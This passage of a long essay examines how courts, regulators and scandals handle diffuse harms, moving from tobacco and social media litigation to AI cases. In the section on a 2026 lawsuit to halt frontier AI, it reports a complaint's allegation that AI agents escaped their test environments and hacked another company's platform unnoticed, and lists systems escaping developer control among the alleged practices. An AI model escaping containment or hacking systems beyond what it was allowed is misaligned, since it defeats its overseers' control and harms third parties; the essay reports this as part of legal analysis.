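A better test would ask voters the same question in towns with a proposed data centre and in similar towns without one. Much higher support for a ban near the sites would be good evidence that concentration matters. If support were about equal, general anger at AI or at electricity prices would be the better explanation. The Ohio poll points towards the second result, but it asked about a temporary rather than a permanent ban, and a statewide average can't show how much stronger feeling was near the sites.

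## How courts treat harm with many causes

A company whose customers and investors are satisfied can still lose in court, because anyone it has injured may sue, including third parties. But to win compensation, they must usually prove a concrete injury, a duty that the company breached, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

Diffuse harms make it difficult to establish injury, duty and causation. American courts generally require an injury that is "concrete and particularized" rather than hypothetical. Justice Evans (2023) explained this test for the California Supreme Court in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*. A reader who is slightly worse informed than before would struggle to meet it. Few statutes or precedents establish what care an AI developer owes to job seekers who have never used its products. Causation is often the hardest to prove.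 The claimant must show that the company's conduct more likely than not caused the injury.

### Ten thousand injuries and no valid claim

Suppose everyone in a country uses a certain product, and yearly cases of an illness rise from 100,000 to 110,000 as a result. The relative risk, or RR, is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, here 1.1. The chance that the product caused any one case is then:

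probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = (1.1 − 1) / 1.1 ≈ 0.09

The product certainly caused 10,000 illnesses, but each of the 110,000 patients has only a 9 percent chance of being ill because of it. If they all sued with only this statistic as evidence, they would all lose. At $100,000 per illness, the company would pay nothing for $1 billion of damage.

| Yearly cases with the product (100,000 without it) | Relative risk | Cases the product caused | Probability for each patient |
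|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 1.1 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 150,000 | 1.5 | 50,000 | 33% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 210,000 | 2.1 | 110,000 | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 900,000 | 90% |

Once the risk has more than doubled, the rule can instead make the company pay for illnesses it didn't cause. At a relative risk of 2.1, all 210,000 patients could win, although 100,000 of them would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal scholars would prefer courts to compensate each claimant in proportion to the probability that the company caused their illness. In the first example, 110,000 patients would each receive an eleventh of their loss, and the company would pay for the 10,000 illnesses it caused. American courts rarely do this outside medical malpractice, where some compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

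The number of people who use the product also matters. If only one person in twenty had used it, users would have had about 5,000 cases without it and 15,000 with it. Their relative risk would be 3, and the probability that the product caused a given user's case would be 67 percent, so the same 10,000 injuries would support successful claims. A widely used chatbot is therefore harder to sue over than a rarely used drug that does equal damage, and researchers will also have fewer non-users to compare with users.

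The formula is only a starting point. In 1995 a federal appeals court required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to present evidence that it doubled the risk, but other courts have been more flexible. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland pointed out in 1999 that a product may cause an illness to occur earlier than it otherwise would have. The number of people harmed is then higher than the number of extra cases, and the formula gives too low a probability. Claimants can also add evidence about themselves, such as evidence that rules out other causes, though a graduate who wasn't hired could rarely do so.

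### When nobody knows which company did it

Sometimes a claimant can prove which product caused an injury but not which company made it. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took. A company with 30 percent of the market would owe $300,000 of a $1 million award.

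Market-share liability requires nearly identical, equally dangerous products and reliable sales figures. Claimants must also show that the product caused their injury. This was easier for DES daughters because the cancer most closely linked to the drug is extremely rare in other young women, whereas unemployment among graduates is common and has many causes. Chatbots also differ in design and safeguards, so a court would have trouble treating a year's use of one as equivalent to a year's use of another.

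### Public nuisance and climate attribution

Governments can also sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the use of a river or a road. They can ask a court to make the responsible parties remove the nuisance, without having to prove what happened to each resident.

Santa Clara County in California sued makers of lead paint under this theory in 2000, and other local governments joined the suit. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. The governments didn't have to show whose paint was on which wall, but they had to show that the companies had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing the danger. An appeals court later limited the order to houses built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the county sued.

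Other courts think this stretches nuisance law too far. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling such drugs. A government that sued over lost news or weaker schooling would face the same objection, and would first have to persuade a judge that the public has a right to be well informed or well taught.

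Climate scientists have made the most progress in proving causation when a harm has countless contributors. They run climate models with and without human emissions, compare how often a particular kind of heatwave occurs, and calculate the share of the risk due to emissions with the same formula that courts use for illnesses. In 2004, Peter Stott and colleagues estimated that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like Europe's in 2003. Doubling the risk is about the point at which a claim of causation becomes more likely than not to be true.

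That result concerns humanity's emissions as a whole, but a court has to judge one company. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who lived below a glacial lake, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He wanted it to pay about 0.5 percent of the cost of flood protection, matching its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 a German appeals court accepted that large emitters could in principle be liable for effects on the other side of the world, but it dismissed his claim because the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about 1 percent.

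Applying this method to AI would require a believable model of the world without AI. Climate scientists can build such a model for the climate because they know the physics of the atmosphere. Economists have no comparable model of the labour market. As the dispute over the missing white-collar jobs showed, they can't yet separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates.

### How the states beat tobacco

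A state can also sue for what a harm has cost its own budget. If the state paid $20,000 to treat each patient in the earlier example, its yearly bill would have risen by $200 million. It could show this from statistics without identifying the 10,000 patients the product had made ill. American states sued the tobacco industry this way after individual smokers had been losing in court for forty years.

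The smokers lost their lawsuits despite strong scientific evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 male patients with other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that the average male smoker's risk of lung cancer was nine to ten times a non-smoker's. A relative risk of 10 gives a 90 percent probability of causation, far above what a court requires.

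Tobacco companies responded by disputing the science and, later, by arguing that smokers had known the risk and chosen it. Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims. They won at trial only twice, and appeals courts reversed both verdicts. In one of them, a New Jersey jury in 1988 awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but found her 80 percent responsible for her illness. Her family dropped the case after the appeals because continuing would have cost too much.

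In 1994 thousands of pages of internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson reached journalists, members of Congress and a professor in California. A paralegal at a law firm working for the company had secretly copied them. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that Brown & Williamson was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The documents reached these people just after the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

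That May, Mississippi became the first state to sue for the cost of treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The industry could hardly use the defence that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Florida passed a law explicitly allowing statistical proof in such cases. Union health funds made similar claims, but federal appeals courts dismissed several of them because the funds' losses were too indirect. States had an advantage over other payers because they could change their own laws and keep paying lawyers.

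Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest tobacco companies, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising and to make millions of internal documents public.

The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers, raising prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. This probably helped public health, since teenagers in particular buy fewer cigarettes when prices rise. The share of American high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003, although higher taxes and anti-smoking campaigns contributed too. Most states spent most of the money on things other than preventing smoking.

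The settlement is the best precedent for making an industry pay for a harm spread across a population. But it came 48 years after Doll and Hill's study, and the states had strong evidence that one product had multiplied the risk of a particular disease. If AI raises the risk of a common problem by 10%, state lawyers will have a far weaker case, even if the total damage is large.

### The social media trials of 2026

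Lawyers for young social media users have followed a similar plan. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post, so the lawyers challenged design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. They argue that a platform that keeps children scrolling has a design defect, much as a car with bad brakes does.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico jury had reached a verdict against Meta the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict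 over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta is challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Several later test cases ended before a jury decided them. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). On 30 October Meta settled with another teenager, who had accused it of making Instagram and Facebook addictive (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*). Jury selection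 had already begun, and the deal left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

The largest sum went to the states. Their trial against Meta opened in federal court in California in August, over claims that its platforms harmed children's mental health and were designed to be addictive. Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* put the potential liability at a trillion dollars and quoted a legal expert who called the fight "existential" for the industry. Consumer protection laws often let states collect a penalty for every violation, which may explain the size of that estimate.

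On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). It settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The payment roughly equals one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

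The Los Angeles verdict concerned one woman's case, although the harm is spread across many users. California juries ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing an injury, so it need not be the only cause. The jury could also consider the woman's own history, which can establish causation even where the average effect on all users is small or disputed. A teenager who sleeps half an hour less each night because of Instagram would be very unlikely to win such a case.

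The states' settlement comes closer to making the diffuse harm itself grounds for a lawsuit, because the states sued over the treatment of children in general. But it creates no binding precedent, and no jury decided how much harm Meta had done or whether its design had caused it, so another company could still contest both points. It is also unclear whether children will be better off, since that depends on how well the new safety measures work.

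The tobacco companies settled with the states four years after internal documents leaked from Brown & Williamson, and Meta settled five years after an employee leaked its research on teenagers in 2021. These cases suggest that such leaks can speed up litigation even when individual claimants struggle, though two cases can't establish a rule. In both, state attorneys general were ready to sue and had a recognisable injury to sue over.

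### The suit to stop frontier AI

State attorneys general have begun suing OpenAI over chatbots, mostly about harm to identifiable users. Four nonprofits filed a much broader case in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more advanced models.

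The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". As Evans explains, a claimant can base a case on a violation of another law, and a practice may be unfair even if no other law forbids it, which helps with harms that no specific rule covers. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, including computer systems.

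Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

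The groups' evidence includes past incidents. According to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not notice for days. The groups also cite unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. They present these concentrated harms as signs of a much larger danger to everyone.

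They also quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Two days before the groups sued, Anthropic warned prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Because AI executives have stated their fears openly, their statements help to prove that they knew of a risk but not that they concealed it. Tobacco executives were easy to accuse of deceit because they hid what they knew.

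The groups are asking for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, rather than damages. One reason is that the Unfair Competition Law allows private claimants only injunctions and restitution, meaning the return of money or property, and reserves civil penalties for government plaintiffs. Damages would also do little about a catastrophe that has not happened, and each claimant would have to prove a loss. A court can issue an injunction earlier, because the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 17203* (2026), covers anyone who "proposes to engage in unfair competition".

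The groups still need an injury of their own. Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public, but voters then limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. In the case Evans decided, the California Medical Association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court ruled that diverting resources this way could count as a loss if the organisation was pursuing a mission it already had and the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit. Even an "identifiable trifle" of economic loss is enough. The AI groups likewise say they had to take resources away from other work. If a judge agrees, they will be able to use their own small loss to challenge a risk to the whole population, without tracing that risk to an individual victim.

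The groups would then have to prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, and persuade a judge to restrain a large part of the industry. California courts sometimes decline to decide cases under this law that would draw them into complex economic policy, which they prefer to leave to legislators and regulators. An order would also leave rivals who are not defendants free to continue. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response.

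The groups want two court orders, both narrower than a ban on AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that one would bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best at the time of filing, and the other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The companies could keep selling their existing models, so employers could still use them in place of junior staff, and students could still use them for homework.

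## When firms are punished for something else

A regulator or claimant who can't prove a diffuse harm may still be able to prove that the company did something else wrong. The best-known precedent is Al Capone, the leading mobster in Chicago in the 1920s. He ran illegal breweries, bribed many of the city's officials and had rivals murdered, and most of the country knew it. Federal prosecutors would have struggled to prove those crimes, so in 1931 they charged him with failing to pay income tax, and a jury convicted him.

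Richman and Stuntz argue in *Al Capone's Revenge* (2005) that the public loses something when prosecutors go after a suspected murderer for a lesser crime such as tax evasion. Voters learn from a murder conviction what happened, who did it and whether the police did their job, but they learn little about the murders from a tax conviction. Other criminals also learned from Capone's case to stay out of the newspapers and "at least pretend to pay your taxes", when they should have learned that running breweries and bribing policemen leads to prison. Anthony Accardo, who inherited much of Capone's organisation and was far less famous, never spent a night in jail and died at 86.

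The two legal scholars also make a good case for the practice. Tax evasion is easier to prove than bribery. Similarly, prosecutors who suspected Martha Stewart, the lifestyle entrepreneur, of insider trading convicted her of lying to investigators, which was much easier to prove. Investigators often find evidence of a small crime while looking for a large one, so prosecuting the small one takes little extra work. Governments can't prosecute every tax cheat, so they may as well choose people they suspect of worse crimes. Prosecuting someone famous also warns more people.

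For many harms from AI, the realistic alternative to punishing a company for something else is not punishing it at all. A sanction for unrelated misconduct could still reduce those harms. Lawyers may obtain internal documents that would otherwise have stayed secret. A regulator may put the company under an order and supervise it for years. The leaders responsible may lose their jobs, or the company may lose its allies in government and fail to block a new law.

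### What a piracy case brought out

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. Their lawyers obtained records of how the company had built its library, and Judge William Alsup described them in a ruling in June 2025. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. In 2024 the company switched to buying printed books. It bought millions, many second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

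Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He ruled the same for scanning books Anthropic had bought, but not for keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, and the case came to cover about 480,000 works, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered only past conduct, and not what Claude writes.

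The settlement probably does deter piracy, because $3,000 a copy is far more than a book normally costs. But many authors were more worried that machine-written books would compete with theirs, and the settlement did nothing to change that. Anthropic had already found that it could get the same books lawfully by buying second-hand copies, which earns their authors nothing. The payment was also less than 1 percent of the company's value, which investors had just put at $183 billion.

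Authors did raise the threat to their livelihoods in court. Alsup dismissed the argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Two days later, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, rejected that comparison in a similar case against Meta. He thought that AI systems could flood the market with, for example, romance and spy novels, and that authors could often defeat a fair use defence on that ground. Meta still won, because the 13 authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence that the market for their books was being harmed.

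The documents from the Anthropic case could not have filled that gap. Lawyers can demand records relevant to their claim, and download records show where a company got its books but not how many sales each author later lost. A trial on the piracy claims, set for December 2025, might have revealed more about the company, but the settlement cancelled it.

### An order that lasts twenty years

Facebook's penalty came with more continuing obligations. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Facebook had broken a privacy order it had accepted in 2012. The commission alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and had used phone numbers they gave for security to target advertisements. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty any company had faced.

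Critics at the time had much wider complaints. *Accounting for the “harms” of social media firms* (Yusuff, Whittle and Mueller, 2023) analyses congressional hearings at which Mark Zuckerberg had to answer for Facebook's alleged harms. The hearings kept returning to disputes over what harm the company had caused and who was responsible for it. The commission penalised Facebook without settling either dispute, because it needed only to show a breach of the 2012 order.

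The financial penalty seems to have had little effect. It was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the share price rose by almost 2 percent on the day newspapers reported the amount. That rise may only reflect investors' relief that the penalty was no larger, since Facebook had already warned them to expect up to $5 billion.

The order that came with the fine lasts 20 years. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, and an outside assessor checks the programme every two years. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. But two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the company's business model. Facebook could keep collecting personal data and using it to sell advertisements,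 provided it followed the procedures and told the truth about them.

The order seems to have later affected more than privacy procedures. In 2023 the commission accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of failing to comply fully with it, and proposed banning the company from making money from the data of users under 18. The commission could propose this under the existing order without waiting for Congress to pass a law, although Meta challenged its authority in court. Meta also came to run internal reviews for risks to young people and for the spread of falsehoods, according to documents that NPR described in 2025. The privacy order may have helped establish that habit, but it doesn't require those reviews. The same documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, though the company said it would automate only low-risk decisions.

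### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI. CNA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) says that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that the US government suspects of helping China get chips that export rules forbid it to buy. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang told senators he did not believe she was one.

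On 23 November, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, hours after President Trump called for his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump has acknowledged that a falling stock market was one reason he supported Huang (AP, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Investors normally add to the pressure on a disgraced executive, but their alarm at losing Huang helped him return, much as employees' threats to leave helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI in 2023. Eleven days was also too little time for a successor to change how Nvidia sold its chips.

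The scandal did more to bring out information. Huang spent more than 11 hours answering questions from House members in private, then testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also revealed that Nvidia's top lawyer had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments there. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and had itself complied with every export rule. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

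Much of the questioning was about the affairs. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the main questions were how Huang had raised profits by endangering national security and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This is the confusion Richman and Stuntz describe. An executive at another chipmaker could reasonably conclude from the resignation that the mistake was not telling the board about a relationship.

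Nvidia's political standing suffered more than its leadership. The day Huang resigned, the Speaker of the House saw a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China, and lawmakers were already pressing for four bills, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

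Officials are unlikely to have drafted such a rule in the few days after the story broke. Lawmakers were also already moving in July to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the day of Huang's Senate testimony, the committee's chairman gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the defence bill. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

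The scandal seems to have increased support for measures that people already wanted. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups suing to stop more advanced models. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over exports. He may be too hopeful, since he campaigns for regulation.

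Huang's private conduct led to a debate about exports because the woman he had not told his board about had worked for a customer under suspicion. His private conduct has no such connection to AI's effects on jobs, schools or news, and none of the four bills would change what American developers do with Nvidia's chips at home.

### Pledges made after a scandal

Nvidia also offered its own changes, expanding its export control and national security programmes three days before the Senate hearing (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Huang told senators about software that could help locate chips, but added that some customers and countries might not accept it. The Chip Security Act, one of the four bills, would require companies to track their advanced chips even if customers objected.

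Companies often make voluntary promises when a scandal hurts their reputation, even on unrelated subjects. *Greening Criminal Records* (Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera, 2024) studied climate promises by 771 American companies between 2010 and 2019. Federal authorities had prosecuted 75 of them for crimes such as bribery, fraud or money laundering. Like the study of newspaper closures, the paper used difference-in-differences, in this case to estimate how a scandal affected how many targets a company set for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

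After a scandal, companies adopted an average of 0.31 more emissions targets than they otherwise would have, a 24 percent rise on the usual average of 1.28. Almost the whole increase came from intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output. The number of targets for total emissions hardly changed overall, and targets covering emissions from suppliers and customers did not rise significantly.

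An intensity target is easier to meet because a growing company can meet it while polluting more. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and promises to cut emissions per product by 20 percent. If it then makes 50 percent more products, it can emit 120 tonnes and still keep its promise.

The researchers chose financial crimes because a company caught bribing officials has no obvious legal reason to promise lower emissions. They also checked whether companies had appointed greener directors after the scandals, and found no significant change in the make-up of boards. They concluded that companies were trying to repair their general reputation. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study included only 75 prosecuted companies, and since it counted promises, it doesn't show whether emissions fell.

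An experiment with 1,752 Americans suggests why a company might think such promises worthwhile. Everyone read about an invented company. Some also read that it was involved in a corruption scandal abroad, and half of each group then read that it had adopted an emissions target. They rated the company from 0 to 10:

| What people read about | Average overall rating | Average environmental rating |
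|---|---|---|
| Neither scandal nor target | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Target only | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Scandal only | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Scandal and target | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The target reversed about 40 percent of the drop in overall rating caused by the scandal. It also made the corrupt company seem about as green as an honest one with no target. Most of the benefit came from people who already liked companies, and the target hardly changed the views of those who distrusted business.

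A company that makes such a promise also has little to fear from breaking it. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023) examined 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020, whether or not they had been through a scandal. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and news media covered only three of those failures. The targets of another 320 disappeared. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives the example of Finnair, which had promised to cut the intensity of its emissions by about 17 percent by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention that target but contained two new ones for later dates.

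An AI developer could do something similar. After an accounting scandal, it might promise to halve the share of its chatbot's answers that mislead students. If use of the chatbot then tripled, the number of misleading answers students receive would rise by 50 percent, and the company could still announce that it had met its goal.

### The cheapest way to avoid the next penalty

Suppose a regulator has just fined a developer $5 billion for breaking privacy rules, and the developer could halve a diffuse harm for $800 million a year. The developer owes the $5 billion whether or not it reduces the harm, so the fine gives it no reason to spend the $800 million.

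The calculation changes if regulators investigate most closely the companies they think do the most damage, as prosecutors did with Capone. Suppose that halving the harm would lower the yearly chance of another $5 billion fine from 30 to 10 percent. The developer would save an expected $1 billion a year (0.2 × $5 billion), so the $800 million would be worth spending. Fines for other offenses would then discourage the harm, even if nobody could prove it.

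But the developer may have a cheaper option, which is to fix only the offence it was fined for. If following the privacy rules perfectly would cost $100 million a year and make another fine very unlikely, the developer would do that without reducing the diffuse harm. Similarly, Anthropic could avoid further piracy claims by buying used books, and OpenAI could end the 2024 anger over its exit agreements by dropping the offending terms.

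Punishing a firm for something else reduces a diffuse harm when the firm's cheapest way to avoid being punished again also reduces that harm. This is most likely when the punished conduct also causes the diffuse harm. For example, a privacy order that stopped a company from collecting certain data would also limit what its AI systems could infer from that data, but an order that only required honest notices and regular reviews would not.

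A sanction can also help if it weakens a company when legislators have a rule ready against the harm itself, as they did for chip exports. Without such a rule, or a remedy that directly addresses the harm, the company can accept the penalty and continue the harmful practice.

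## What AI scandals have produced so far

Most AI incidents that reach the news lead to a statement from whoever was responsible and not much more. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, sorted what followed 1,060 incidents in a public database called AIAAIC. A single incident could have several outcomes:

| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 51% |
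| An investigation | 34% |
| A lawsuit | 17% |
| Removal of content or a product recall | 11% |
| A penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
| A change to the AI system's design | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| A new law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| The end of a product or feature | 4% |

Many of the statements were denials or attempts to blame someone else. Public authorities had a part in 101 of the 114 incidents that ended in a penalty, and regulators with a rule to enforce can act without public outcry. The study recorded outcry in only 95 incidents, so at least 19 of the penalties came without any.

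These counts are approximate. The language model GPT-4 Turbo classified most of the incidents, and it correctly classified 87 percent of outcomes in a test sample that people had also coded. Mistakes matter most for rare outcomes. If the model had wrongly found compensation in 5 percent of the incidents that had none, it would have added about 50 incidents to a total of only 65.

### Who gets an answer

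*From Incidents to Insights*, by Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from another collection, the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had labelled 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as official responses from whoever built or ran the system, but only five of those reports were. The others recorded the reactions of victims, parents and legislators, or remarks that companies made in response to journalists and regulators. Xiao and colleagues counted such remarks as statements, which helps explain why their figure is so much higher.

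The 48 incidents don't give a reliable response rate. The editors began labelling responses only in 2023, and nearly all the reports come from English-language media. A handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each, and one said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when they ran out of time. Journalists also prefer surprising stories. Comparisons between similar incidents are therefore more reliable than totals, and neither database can show how often slow harms go unanswered.

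Incidents drew a response more often when nobody knew who had developed the system or put it to use than when a single known organisation had done both. Roughly 15 percent of the incidents with unknown makers drew a response, compared with roughly 4 percent of those involving a single known organisation. The incidents with unknown makers made up 9 percent of the total but 29 percent of those with a response, while those involving a single known organisation made up 45 percent of the total but only 33 percent of those with a response. When the makers were unknown, the responses came from other people.

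About four fifths of the incidents with unknown makers involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of its students were circulating. A 14-year-old student said there were more than 30 victims. The police had little evidence because they could not recover the images, and the student and her mother found that the law offered little help. They lobbied legislators in Washington. New Jersey made such images a crime in April 2025, and a month later a federal law required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Her campaign was one of several behind the federal law.

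The researchers think people mobilised partly because the victims had no other remedy. If so, a political response is possible without a clear culprit, as long as the victims are identifiable and people understand what happened to them. The debate focused almost entirely on punishing whoever made the images and largely overlooked the social media companies that let people share them anonymously.

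The study found tentative signs that organisations get fuller answers from companies than individuals do. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post. In 2023, Microsoft's news service placed an AI-generated poll beside a Guardian article about a young woman's death, inviting readers to guess how she had died. The newspaper complained, and Microsoft opened an investigation within a month. The Guardian was a business partner, so we would expect this response if companies mainly answer to those who can change the terms of a deal. But the comparison rests on very few cases, and Microsoft may have become more careful over those seven years.

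Even serious harm to identifiable people often drew no response. The researchers found only one response to incidents in which government agencies had used AI from a known outside developer: Detroit police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The researchers found no case in which a large developer responded to harm caused by another business's product built on its language model. Many people now encounter AI through such products.

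### Chatbots and young users

Scandals over chatbots and teenagers have changed products more than most other AI scandals have. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become emotionally attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. On August 14, 2025, Reuters published leaked Meta guidelines that had let chatbots flirt with children. The guidelines were more than 200 pages long, and Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death.

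Officials and companies responded quickly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the Reuters story, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. By the end of August, Meta had said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, and Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

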